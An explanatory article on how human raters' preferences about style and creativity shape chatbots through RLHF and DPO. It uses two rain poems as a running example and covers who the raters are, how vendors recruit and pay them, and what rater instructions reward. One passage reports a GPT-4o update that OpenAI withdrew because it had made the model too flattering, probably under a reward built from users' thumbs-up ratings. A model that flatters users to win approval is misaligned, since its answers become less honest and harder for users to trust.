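# Whose taste AI models learn when human raters judge style and creativity

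## From a rater's choice to a model's behaviour

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that write by repeatedly estimating which piece of text should come next. Their makers train them first on a vast amount of existing writing and then, in a phase called post-training, on material that shows what a good answer looks like. Some of that material comes from raters (also called annotators, labelers or data workers), who read two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Their recorded choices, known as preference data, mostly affect the tone, length and layout of a model's answers, and the kind of story or poem it writes when nobody has asked for a particular kind.

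Suppose somebody types "write a poem about rain", and a rater sees two replies.

> The rain comes softly, drop by drop,  
> It taps the roof and will not stop,  
> And every flower lifts its head  
> To drink before it goes to bed.

> Rain since noon.  
> The neighbour has left her washing out  
> and nobody is in to tell.

Neither poem contains a mistake, but the rater still has to choose one. The first rhymes, keeps a steady beat and ends in comfort. The second does not rhyme, and it leaves the reader to work out that the washing is getting soaked. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets the reader the same task with two real poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o. Lambert contrasts this task, where somebody's preference has to stand in for a right answer, with asking who the president of the United States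 is.

### What the choice can express

A choice between two answers can rest on correctness, on a taste that some group shares, or on a personal liking.

An answer is correct when it meets a standard that doesn't depend on who is judging. If the request had been for a poem in which every sentence starts with R, a few lines of code could check each reply. But the request was only for a poem about rain, and both poems are about rain, so a rater can't use correctness to choose between them.

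Shared taste is agreement within a group about what is good, which no further fact would show to be wrong. Subscribers to a poetry magazine might mostly pick the washing-line poem, while people choosing a verse for a greetings card might mostly pick the one about flowers. A personal liking is just as stable, but it belongs to one person. A rater whose mother always forgot the washing may love the washing-line poem for a reason no other rater shares.

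Psychologists of art tell these last two apart by having people rate the same things twice. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 faces, then rate them all again a week later. If nearly everyone rates some paintings above others, that part of the variation is shared taste. If one woman rates a painting highly both times while the rest rate it low both times, that is private taste. If she gives it a six one week and a three the next, much of the difference is noise. The second session is essential because private taste and noise look the same after a single round. A single click on one of the rain poems provides even less information than one round, since it records only one person's judgment of one pair.

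The wording of the question also matters. Leder and colleagues told half of the women to go by their own taste and the other half to judge as people in general would. Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024) point out in *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* that, without such guidance, people can take a request to judge beauty as a question about either accepted standards or what they feel at that moment. A rater asked "Which response is better?" about two poems faces the same ambiguity.

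### From predicting text to answering requests

Every chatbot starts as a base model, a language model that has so far been trained only to predict text and makes a poor assistant. Lambert gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, prompted with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders, like a badly scraped web page. Asked for a poem about rain, a base model might write one, or it might continue with a list of other homework assignments.

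Developers next train the base model to predict good answers to a large set of requests. People write these answers or, more often now, stronger language models do. This training teaches the model the question-and-answer format and already some taste, since whoever writes the example poems decides whether they rhyme.

The model can now produce its own answers, and raters compare them. Comparison is popular because many people who could not write either rain poem can say which they would rather read. Some rating screens allow a tie, while raters for an early version of Claude used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to lean one way. Developers usually discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which answer won. The winner only has to be better than the other answer in the rater's view, so it can still be a bad poem.

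Developers use the pairs to fit a reward model, which predicts as a single number how much raters would like a given answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well, using reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries things out and shifts towards whatever earns reward. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its best-known early use, in which OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The team used about 13,000 requests for the worked examples, 33,000 for the comparisons and 31,000 for the final optimisation. They stated that the resulting model follows the wishes of "a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers, and not broader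 human values.

Developers in 2026 rarely stop at three steps. Lambert describes recipes with many rounds of training, a growing share of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers (mathematics, code), and, in some laboratories, a last stage that merges several specialist models into one. Language models also now make many of the comparisons that people used to make, though the leading companies do not publish what share. Because a program cannot check style or creativity the way it checks a sum, developers still depend on preferences to train for them.

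### From choices to scores

Turning choices into numbers takes an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams from their wins and losses:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P(A beats B) is the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B. The scores of the two answers are r_A and r_B, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. When the scores are equal, the chance is one half. As A's score rises further above B's, the chance approaches one but never reaches it.

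If 100 raters see the rain poems and 70 choose the rhymed one, the gap between the poems' scores is the natural logarithm of 0.70/0.30, or about 0.85. A 90/10 split would mean a gap of about 2.20. Only the gap has meaning, so a reward can't be read like a mark out of ten. Scores of 10.85 and 10 fit the 70/30 split exactly as well as scores of 0.85 and 0.

The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small added part that outputs one number, the score. Training on many different pairs adjusts it to give the raters' recorded choices the highest possible probability. For each pair, the penalty is −log P(winner beats loser). If the reward model gave the winner a 70 per cent chance, the penalty is about 0.36. At 30 per cent, the penalty is about 1.20, and training adjusts the scores more. After enough pairs, the reward model can score a poem that no rater has seen.

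That number combines many influences on a rater's choice. In *Lecture 8*, a 2026 lecture on preference data, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the rater's psychology and culture and the design of the screen. The number also doesn't show how raters differ from one another. Each of the 100 raters may waver and pick the rhymed poem seven times in ten, or 70 may love rhyme and always pick it while 30 hate it and never do. Either way the split is 70/30, so the gap is 0.85.

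In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) call the usual practice of using one reward function for the whole population the preference homogeneity assumption. They instead divide people into user types, each with its own reward function. The chance that A beats B across the population is then the average of the chances within the types. People who love rhyme and people who hate it would be two such types, and a single Bradley-Terry score cannot represent them separately.

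### From scores to behaviour

If developers simply pushed for the highest score, the model might settle on one winning poem and write it for everybody. It might also drift into strange text that the reward model overrates, because nothing like it was among the answers that raters compared. So developers charge for distance. They keep a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage, the reference model, and maximise

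average reward − β × (divergence from the reference model)

The divergence (in full, the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and is zero only if they have not moved. The number β (beta) sets the penalty for moving, so a large β keeps the model close to where it started.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

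π(y|x) = (1/Z(x)) × π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β)

Here x is the request and y is one possible answer. On the left, π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives that answer. In reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities for all possible answers are called its policy. On the right, π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability of giving the same answer, and r(x,y) is the answer's reward. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy is therefore proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(r(x,y)/β).

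Lambert's version of the proof combines the reward with the divergence term, so that the quantity to minimise becomes the divergence between π and the right-hand side of the formula, plus a term that doesn't depend on π. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two sides are identical, so the minimum is where π equals the right-hand side. Real training gets close to this optimum at best.

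Suppose a model can write only the two rain poems, and the reference model writes each half the time. With a gap of 0.85 and β at 1, the trained model writes the rhymed poem 70 per cent of the time, which matches the raters' split. With a smaller β, the same gap has a larger effect, so a slight preference can become a habit. The result also depends on the reference model. If it had written the rhymed poem only 20 per cent of the time, the same gap with β at 1 would raise that to about 37 per cent, still a minority. If the reference model would never give an answer, the trained model won't either, however much raters would have liked it. A finished model's style therefore depends on the original text and the worked examples as well as the raters, and a habit in the finished model isn't enough to show which of them caused it.

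RLHF in this form is laborious, because it needs a separate reward model and a training loop that keeps generating answers and scoring them. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without both. Rafailov and colleagues turn the formula round and solve it for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Apart from the last term, an answer's reward depends only on how much more probable the trained model makes it than the reference model did. The last term contains Z(x), which nobody can compute because it requires adding up every possible answer to a request. It cancels because both poems answer the same request, and so share the same Z(x), and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards. P(A beats B) then depends only on the probabilities from the two models, so developers can train the language model directly on the recorded pairs. Each training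 step raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with a bigger correction when the model currently has the pair in the wrong order.

In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same objective. They can still produce different models, because ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, while reinforcement learning scores new answers as the model changes. Lambert also notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, with the rejected answer's falling faster, and that researchers don't understand the exact effect of this well. With either method, the model learns a preference for the flowers over the washing only from the recorded choices.

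### Where somebody's taste can enter

Recruitment is the first influence on the result. A company that happens to hire people who love rhyme will collect a 90/10 split where another would have collected 70/30, and the calculation works the same way on either. Raters then follow instructions, which are often long and seldom seen outside the company. An instruction to favour warmth or vivid detail could settle the choice between the rain poems before anyone has read them. Working conditions also matter, because the second poem takes a moment to appreciate and a rater who is short of time may not spend that long on it.

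After the raters have finished, somebody has to merge their answers and decide whether to treat the 30 who disliked the rhyme as error or as people with a different taste. During optimisation, developers choose β and decide when to stop. More recently, taste has also entered through rubrics, which are written lists of what a good answer should contain. When a language model scores answers against a rubric, the scores partly reflect the taste of whoever wrote it.

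## Who does the rating

Developers publish very little about their raters. The fullest accounts, from 2022, describe small groups of mostly young, well-educated people who rated the predecessors of today's chatbots. The workforce has since grown to hundreds of thousands, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from journalists and job advertisements.

### The raters of 2022

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Ouyang and colleagues sent them a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. Half were men, 44 per cent were women and about 6 per cent chose "nonbinary / other". Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22 per cent, Americans made up 17 per cent, and the rest were of seven other nationalities. Nearly three-quarters were under 35. Seventeen of the 19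 had a university degree, and none had a doctorate.

Those percentages represent very few people. There were about four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis and three Americans, so two more American replies would have made Americans the largest group. About half of the contractors didn't reply. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check how much rating the respondents had done. The published results cover gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but for a choice between the two rain poems, it would probably be more useful to know whether a rater reads poetry.

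Anthropic used a different group of raters in its early work. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) recruited workers in the United States from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and later added some from Upwork. According to the summary in Chalkidis's *Decoding Alignment* (2025), 68 per cent of the workers were white, men and women were almost equal in number, about 80 per cent were 45 or younger, and more than 70 per cent had a degree.

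Roughly 20 of these workers produced about 80 per cent of the data. Bai and colleagues kept working with those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied, guessing that people who write well also judge answers well. That's a reasonable guess, but people who write elaborate messages may also prefer elaborate replies.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) gives fuller numbers for a related Anthropic project, in which 324 American workers tried to provoke harmful answers. Two-thirds of the workers had a degree, compared with about one-third of the US population. About 50 of the 324 workers made about 80 per cent of the attempts.

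A demographic survey counts each rater once, however many comparisons they make, so it can describe the raters accurately and still misrepresent the data. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer the rhymed rain poem to the unrhymed one, but the ten busiest raters make 80 per cent of the comparisons and only three of those ten prefer the rhymed poem. The rhymed poem then wins about 39 per cent of the recorded choices, and a reward model trained on them learns to score the unrhymed poem higher, even though most raters preferred the rhymed one.

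Google also published demographic tables of the raters for its early chatbot, described in *LaMDA* (2022). People aged 25 to 34 were over-represented, which the team attributed to how it sourced raters. The team acknowledged that the raters might not reflect the chatbot's users.

### The workforce of 2025 and 2026

Developers now buy much of this work from vendors, which recruit and manage the raters. There can be several firms between a rater and a model. Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a report for The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. One of them, Katya (a pseudonym), answered a LinkedIn advertisement from a firm called Crossing Hurdles. The link led to Mercor, a vendor, where an AI named Melvin interviewed her on camera. After she was hired, her managers referred to the company whose model she was training only as "the client". Vendors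 also recruit through one another. In early 2024, according to *Feeding the machine*, Scale AI asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers.

That request was part of a wider move from general crowd workers to professionals. Dzieza explains that grading by general raters had produced chatbots that sounded smart but were still unreliable, except in programming, where answers can be checked. For other fields, developers began paying professionals to write rubrics. Vendors have advertised for chefs, archivists, police sergeants and wildlife scientists, and one advertisement sought experts in "North American early to mid-teen humor".

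The published head counts measure different things. Mercor says around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees but doesn't say how many are active. Handshake, a job site for students and graduates that moved into training data, has employed some 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers on a single OpenAI project, according to beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*, an extract from Business Insider.

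None of these figures is a count of people who judge style. Workers for the same vendors also tag what videos contain or mark, to the millisecond, when someone in a recording starts and stops talking. Others write example answers or rubrics instead of comparing answers.

Pay is just as hard to determine. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters have advertised up to $400 an hour for lawyers. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, mentions offers of up to $1,000 from Surge AI for the expertise of start-up chief executives. Advertised rates are offers, usually to people with the scarcest skills, so they don't show what a typical rater earned.

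According to the same summary, Mercor was paying its professionals over $1.5 million a day. That is about $10.5 million a week, or $350 for each of 30,000 people, which is seven hours' work at $50 an hour. This is a rough estimate, because the pay and headcount figures are round and date from different months, but it suggests that the average worker on the platform earns far less than a full-time wage.

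General crowd work also continues. Dzieza describes a Mercor project for Meta in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for $21 an hour. Mercor ended the project in November 2025 and invited the workers to a new one, which turned out to be the same job at $16 an hour.

### Writers and other creative workers

The move to professionals has brought in people who earn, or used to earn, a living from their taste. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists underemployed writers and creatives among the main groups in the better-paid part of the industry, alongside laid-off professionals, full-time employees who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. The workers in Dzieza's report include a screenwriter with credits on several streaming shows and a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. Another, Chris, drafted episodes of an unscripted television show until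 the producers turned to ChatGPT, and then accepted an offer to write a whole science-fiction screenplay for an AI company. OpenAI has reportedly worked with music students from the Juilliard School to teach a model to compose, according to Axios' *New gig alert* (2025).

If these people are judging stories and music, their taste could differ a good deal from the 2022 crowd workers'. But a vendor that hires a writer doesn't necessarily ask for a writer's judgment. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a freelance journalist named Osborne describes working on Meta's model. He checks AI-generated videos, prompts and opening lines for clarity, visual errors and inappropriate content. "I feel like I'm not using journalism skills at all," he said. Raters' former occupations are therefore weak evidence about the taste in the data unless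 we also know what the vendor asked them to judge.

### How recruitment selects

Location is the simplest filter on who becomes a rater. Bai and colleagues kept to Mechanical Turk workers in the United States after finding that workers from other countries produced considerably lower-quality data, though they based this on spot-checks rather than a systematic study. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) used 550 raters, mostly in the United States and Britain, because those were the raters available. Wage law can also limit where raters come from. When Mercor cut its rate to $16, a supervisor told workers that the company would not actively hire in states with a higher minimum wage, which ruled out new recruits from California.

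Language also limits who can rate. At least 96 per cent of the requests in InstructGPT's data were in English, so only people who read English well could rate the answers. Choosing raters by writing quality, as at Anthropic, favours people who write fluently. Mercor applicants must also do well in an interview with an AI, then agree to a background check and monitoring software. Katya applied for dozens of jobs on such platforms and got three, which Dzieza calls a normal ratio. Someone who judges poetry well could be excluded at any of these steps without being tested on that skill.

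Applicants must also hear about the work, and they do so through particular networks. Handshake started with students and recent graduates. Slashdot's *College Grads Are Pursuing a New Career Path*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, attributes the supply of graduates to cuts in research funding and a stalled market for entry-level jobs. The screenwriter in Dzieza's report found Mercor through a link a colleague posted in a Facebook group for the Writers Guild of America. Mercor pays several hundred dollars for a successful referral, which gives its workers a reason to recruit people they know.

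The irregular hours also limit who can do this work. Projects stop without warning and restart weeks later, often in the evening, and the tasks go to whoever responds fastest. A television worker, in an essay excerpted by Longreads (2026), describes the rating screen, the chat channel and the shared documents all disappearing with no explanation. Katya applied for a job in a coffee shop because she wanted to know her hours from week to week. The reports suggest that the people who take the work are more often those with no better option than those with savings and free evenings. The screenwriter, a single mother, took evening tasks because she needed the money. Futurism cites a study led by the labour researcher Tim Newman in which about 86 per cent of data workers had struggled to pay their bills the previous year, and nearly a quarter had relied on public assistance.

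Developers are sometimes happy with a lopsided group of raters. *HPSv3* (2025) presents a model that predicts which of two images people will prefer. About 89 per cent of its raters were between 18 and 40, and they included students, freelancers and artists. The team considered the raters' age an advantage, on the grounds that young people know current fashions, and wrote that the ratings captured the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers". Such ratings may suit a company selling clothes, but they would be a poor basis for a general claim about what people find beautiful.

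This selection matters only if different people would have rated differently, and some evidence suggests they might not. The 550 raters mentioned above chose the better of two actions in a series of imagined situations, and their preferences were consistent across the nationalities, ages and genders that the team recorded. A skewed group of raters may therefore not always produce skewed data. But these raters all came through the same recruitment, mostly in two rich English-speaking countries, and they were judging how to behave, so their agreement doesn't imply that people would agree about poems.

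### Users as raters

Some raters are unpaid users. ChatGPT and most of its competitors have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their answers. On public comparison sites such as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. These votes fit the Bradley-Terry formula because they compare two answers, as a paid rater's choices do, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't fit directly because it rates only one.

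Users have a big advantage over paid raters because they know what they wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their raters had not written most of the requests and could misread what the customer intended. A user who wants a rain poem for a four-year-old knows that a poem with flowers suits the child better than one with a washing line, while a paid rater who sees only "write a poem about rain" has to guess. Bai and colleagues partly avoided this problem by having their workers write the requests as well as judge the answers, but the workers made up those requests because they were paid to.

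Nobody trains the users who rate answers, gives them instructions or checks their work, and developers may know little about who they are. Only a self-selected minority of users click, and a click may show only that an answer was pleasant to read. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering, and later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

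People can become raters without knowing it. Anthropic's early reward models trained on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before they trained on any choices by hired workers. Chalkidis describes the communities' upvotes as the sign of preference in those comparisons. Somebody who upvoted a joke on Reddit was judging it for other Reddit users and had no reason to think about how a chatbot should talk.

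### What developers disclose now

Chalkidis reviewed the public documentation of six model families, up to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, partly to learn how the developers hired and prepared their raters. OpenAI had published the InstructGPT survey but gave no further information from GPT-4 onwards. Anthropic said for both Claude 3 and Claude 4 that it works with several data platforms, which engage and manage the workers. Google said of Gemini that it considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but did not make clear whether these include preference data. Chalkidis did not find how many people rated these companies' current models, where the raters lived or what education they had. He left out the French company Mistral because its documentation contained no meaningful discussion of the subject.

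The technical reports also often give only partial reasons, or none, for how developers selected their raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists some of the decisions every developer has to make, such as how many raters to hire, whether they should represent the wider population, and whether to drop a rater who gives too many unexpected answers.

Raters may not know who the client is, and their contracts forbid them to name it, even to colleagues. One Mercor agreement allows workers to describe their job only in general terms, such as providing expertise in some field "to improve models for a top AI lab". Journalists can therefore establish that screenwriters do this work, but can seldom find out which chatbot they helped train.

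## What raters are told to reward, and how they are screened

Employers usually give raters written instructions describing a good answer, and some hire mainly people whose choices resemble the employer's. A preference recorded as a rater's may therefore have come from whoever wrote the instructions.

### Three roles for a rater

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto describes three roles that designers can give to raters: extension, evidence and authority. In extension, raters apply the designers' preferences to cases that the designers have no time to judge. Raters who give evidence help the designers learn a fact, such as whether a dosage is correct, or a community's views, such as whether people find a word offensive. Raters with authority decide on behalf of the public, so the designers have a reason to accept the decision even when they disagree.

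Suppose a designer likes the rhymed rain poem and a rater picks the unrhymed one. If the rater's job is to extend the designer's judgment, the rater has made a mistake and the designer can overrule it. If the job is to give evidence about what readers like, a designer who ignores the choice learns less about readers. If the rater has authority, the choice counts because of whom the rater represents. A lone rater has little such authority. Coyne argues that authority requires a random or representative group, and usually also a company that has agreed to let the group decide.

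The role affects whom a developer should hire, what to ask them, how to check their work and how to combine their answers. The table summarises Coyne's advice.

| Role | Whom to hire | A fitting question | How to check the answers | How to merge them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare them with the designers' answers or with other raters' | Usually a single winner |
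| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Compare them with other raters' answers | Usually a single winner |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know its views well | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Avoid both comparisons | Keep the share who gave each answer |
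| Authority | A random, representative group | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Avoid both comparisons | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

Agreement between raters is a sensible check when there is one answer to converge on, whether a fact or the designers' opinion, but it works poorly for evidence about a community's taste, where the disagreement is part of what the designers want to learn. Coyne also considers it inconsistent to combine extension with authority. A company can't pick raters for agreeing with it, correct them when they don't, and then present their choices as the public's, because it would seem to have handed over responsibility that it had kept.

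For style, Coyne recommends extension, perhaps mixed with evidence about what customers like. No fact settles whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks to people. This is a good argument about tone, but it is less convincing for poems, because someone who asks for a poem about rain isn't asking for it in the company's voice.

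### How OpenAI chose and instructed InstructGPT's raters

Coyne's main example of extension is InstructGPT. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the raters' instructions themselves and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

The researchers also screened candidates in four ways before hiring them. Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers measured how often the flags matched their own. Candidates ranked several answers to the same request by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. Candidates wrote replies to a few delicate requests, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they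 felt able to identify sensitive speech.

The researchers set "soft cutoffs" of 75 per cent agreement on both the flagging and the rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. A candidate just below a cutoff did not automatically fail. Because the last criterion was subjective, the researchers used their own judgment to make the final choice.

The screening was meant mainly to find people who would notice sensitive content and handle it well. But it also included a test in which candidates ranked responses to customers' requests by overall quality. About 46 per cent of the customer requests in the reward model's data asked the model to generate text, a category that included stories, advertisements and rap lyrics. If the test had a similar mix, many of its rankings would have depended partly on taste.

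That mix determines how strongly a 75 per cent cutoff filters candidates by taste. Suppose a test has 100 comparisons, of which 60 have an obviously better answer and 40 are like the rain poems. A careful candidate gets the 60 right. If the candidate's taste is unrelated to the researchers', the candidate will agree with them on about 20 of the other 40, score 80 and pass. An equally careful candidate whose taste runs against theirs might agree on only 10, score 70 and fail.

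The raters who passed the screening followed the researchers' priorities, which changed during the project. While labelling training data, raters had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases. The same rater could therefore have chosen a full answer with one doubtful claim during labelling and a thin but accurate one in the final evaluation, without changing their own opinion of either.

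The evaluation instructions also told raters to favour clear language and mark down answers that rambled or repeated information from the question. In borderline cases, raters had to ask which answer they would rather receive "from a customer assistant who is trying to help you". That test suits a question about a refund. With the rain poems, it probably favours the one with the flowers, because the one with the washing leaves the reader wondering, and few people expect that from a customer assistant.

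Other parts of the instructions were vague. OpenAI told raters to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could reasonably wonder whether this meant the company's idea of helpfulness, the community's or their own. If raters answer this question differently, the data mixes several standards, and Coyne suspects this partly explains why raters so often disagree.

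Anthropic gave its early raters more freedom. Coyne quotes Bai and colleagues, who let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". They did not filter workers by agreement, although they banned a few whose work was very poor. But they kept a chat channel open for discussing hard cases, so the researchers' opinions could still influence the workers' judgments. The employer's taste probably influenced the data for InstructGPT more than the data for the first versions of Claude.

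Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their model pleased only the people who had trained it. Raters who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. This is some evidence that the screening had not produced a model with peculiar tastes. But the test was easy to pass. GPT-3 was only a base model, and the original raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to it 85 per cent of the time. People with very different tastes can agree that a reply should answer the question. To test for taste, the researchers would have needed to compare two competent models with different styles.

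### Warm, natural and never preachy

Most of what outsiders know about more recent instructions comes from leaks. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation, describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. For each request, a contractor summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises a set of replies. According to one of their guides, an excellent reply understands the user's intent, gives accurate help and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

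The summary makes contractors think about the user before the replies. They sometimes also see an overview of the user's past ChatGPT use. If the overview showed that the user teaches a nursery class, raters would have a good reason to choose the poem about flowers, whatever their own taste in poetry.

OpenAI also uses the project to make ChatGPT less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter people and agree with them) and to stop it from presenting itself as human. The company is asking raters to resist sycophancy, which people often enjoy and which users' ratings had probably encouraged in GPT-4o. If raters like praise as users do, an employer who overrides their taste may benefit users.

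Google and Meta have had raters look for "preachy" answers. Training documents obtained by Business Insider in 2025 told freelancers on the platforms Alignerr and Scale AI's Outlier to spot such answers and sometimes rewrite them, removing any hint of lecturing or nudging, even on sensitive or controversial subjects. On one Google project, codenamed Mint, freelancers received lists of sample answers to avoid. The standard was partly commercial, because the companies hoped that friendlier chatbots would increase engagement. A rater who thinks a question about heavy drinking deserves a word of caution may have to mark down an answer that includes one. To apply this rule about tone, raters must also decide how much moral comment an answer should contain.

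The leaks also suggest how much standards can differ between clients. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* summarises another Business Insider investigation, which found that Scale AI had kept project files in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The files included at least seven instruction manuals for work on Google's chatbot Bard, and Meta documents that set standards for how expressive a chatbot's speech should be. A freelancer who switches clients has to apply different standards, so their choices change even if their taste stays the same.

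### The Model Spec as a style guide

In 2024, a year before the Google and Meta documents leaked, OpenAI published the first draft of its *Model Spec*, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI intended researchers and raters to use it as a guide when creating data for RLHF. The company had not yet used the draft in that form, but had based parts of it on its existing RLHF documentation. The objectives included reflecting well on OpenAI, and refusals had to be a sentence long and "never be preachy".

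Later versions said more about style. OpenAI's announcement *sharing the latest model spec* described the default manner as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the model to sound like a colleague rather than a close friend, and to avoid "purple prose", hyperbole and clichéd phrases.

OpenAI's examples set a more exact standard than its rules. In one, a user dreads Monday and wonders how people manage it every week. OpenAI approves a reply that calls the feeling real and suggests planning something small to look forward to, perhaps a good coffee or a playlist. It rejects a reply that proposes an "epic breakfast" and "hype songs" as hyperbolic, and another that recommends a "decadent latte" and comfortable socks because it is not subtle. All three replies offer much the same harmless advice. Plenty of people would like the reply that mentions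 socks, but a rater who had studied this example would know to choose against it.

The 2025 version of the Model Spec addresses most of its instructions to the model, so it doesn't prove that raters saw these examples. It has still become a template for rater instructions. Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, the vendor's guide for its clients, recommends it as a "best-in-class style guide".

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it also retired most of the detailed style guidance so that style could adapt to what people prefer. It kept some firmer defaults, such as approaching questions objectively. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that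 OpenAI wrongly treated some of the deleted sections, such as "love humanity" and "be curious", as style when they were about values.

If OpenAI no longer specifies a tone, the preferences it collects could matter more. But "what people prefer" could refer to the user in the conversation, to users in general or to paid raters, and these groups may want different things. The public Model Spec is also separate from the guides that contractors receive, such as the Project Lily guide that Cox had reported on six weeks earlier. OpenAI could drop a rule from the Model Spec while contractors continued to follow it.

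### Whether instructions change the data

Employers' instructions are evidence of what they wanted from raters, but finding out whether the instructions made a difference requires an experiment that changes them. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets used to test how well models understand language. Crowd workers had written the test questions after reading instructions with a few examples.

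For each dataset, the team identified the most common word pattern in the examples, then searched for it in the questions workers wrote. On average, about 73 per cent of the examples contained this pattern, as did about 61 per cent of the workers' questions. For a task about how long events last, every example used the phrase "how long", and so did 88 per cent of the workers' questions, although they could have asked about "the duration" instead. In five of the datasets, the pattern was more common in the workers' questions than in the examples.

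Parmar and colleagues compared instructions with and without examples for two of the datasets. The dominant pattern was much rarer without examples, so the examples had caused at least part of the repetition. Some of it may also have arisen because "how long" is the obvious way to ask about duration.

The result applies most directly to people who write example answers for a chatbot. They might copy the rhythm of a sample poem as easily as those workers copied "how long". Raters who only compare finished poems could still learn from a guide's examples which kind of poem is supposed to win. Survey researchers have long found that small changes in a question's wording can substantially change people's answers. But for RLHF, Coyne lists the effect of instructions on raters' judgments among the questions that still need empirical work. So the evidence that employers' instructions shape preference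 data comes more from the instructions themselves than from measurements of their effect.

### What the rater still decides

Words such as "natural" leave much to the rater's judgment. The line "The neighbour has left her washing out" is natural in the sense that people talk like that. The rhymed poem is warmer and easier to follow. A rater using the Project Lily guide could defend either choice, because "clear, natural and appropriately warm" doesn't establish which quality matters most. Given a rule against clichés, a rater would mark down the flowers only if they had read enough rain poems to find them familiar.

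Examples don't always help. Mercor's advice to clients includes a sample style guide for people who write example answers. Under this guide, answers can use humour only sparingly, and their enthusiasm should be friendly but not excessive. Its example of a bad answer to a question about photosynthesis is "it's how plants make food from sunlight", which is correct and easier to understand than the approved answer. In the part on language, the good and bad examples are identical, presumably by mistake. The sample rubric for grading the workers is more exact, and lists British spelling and a missing Oxford comma as examples of minor errors.

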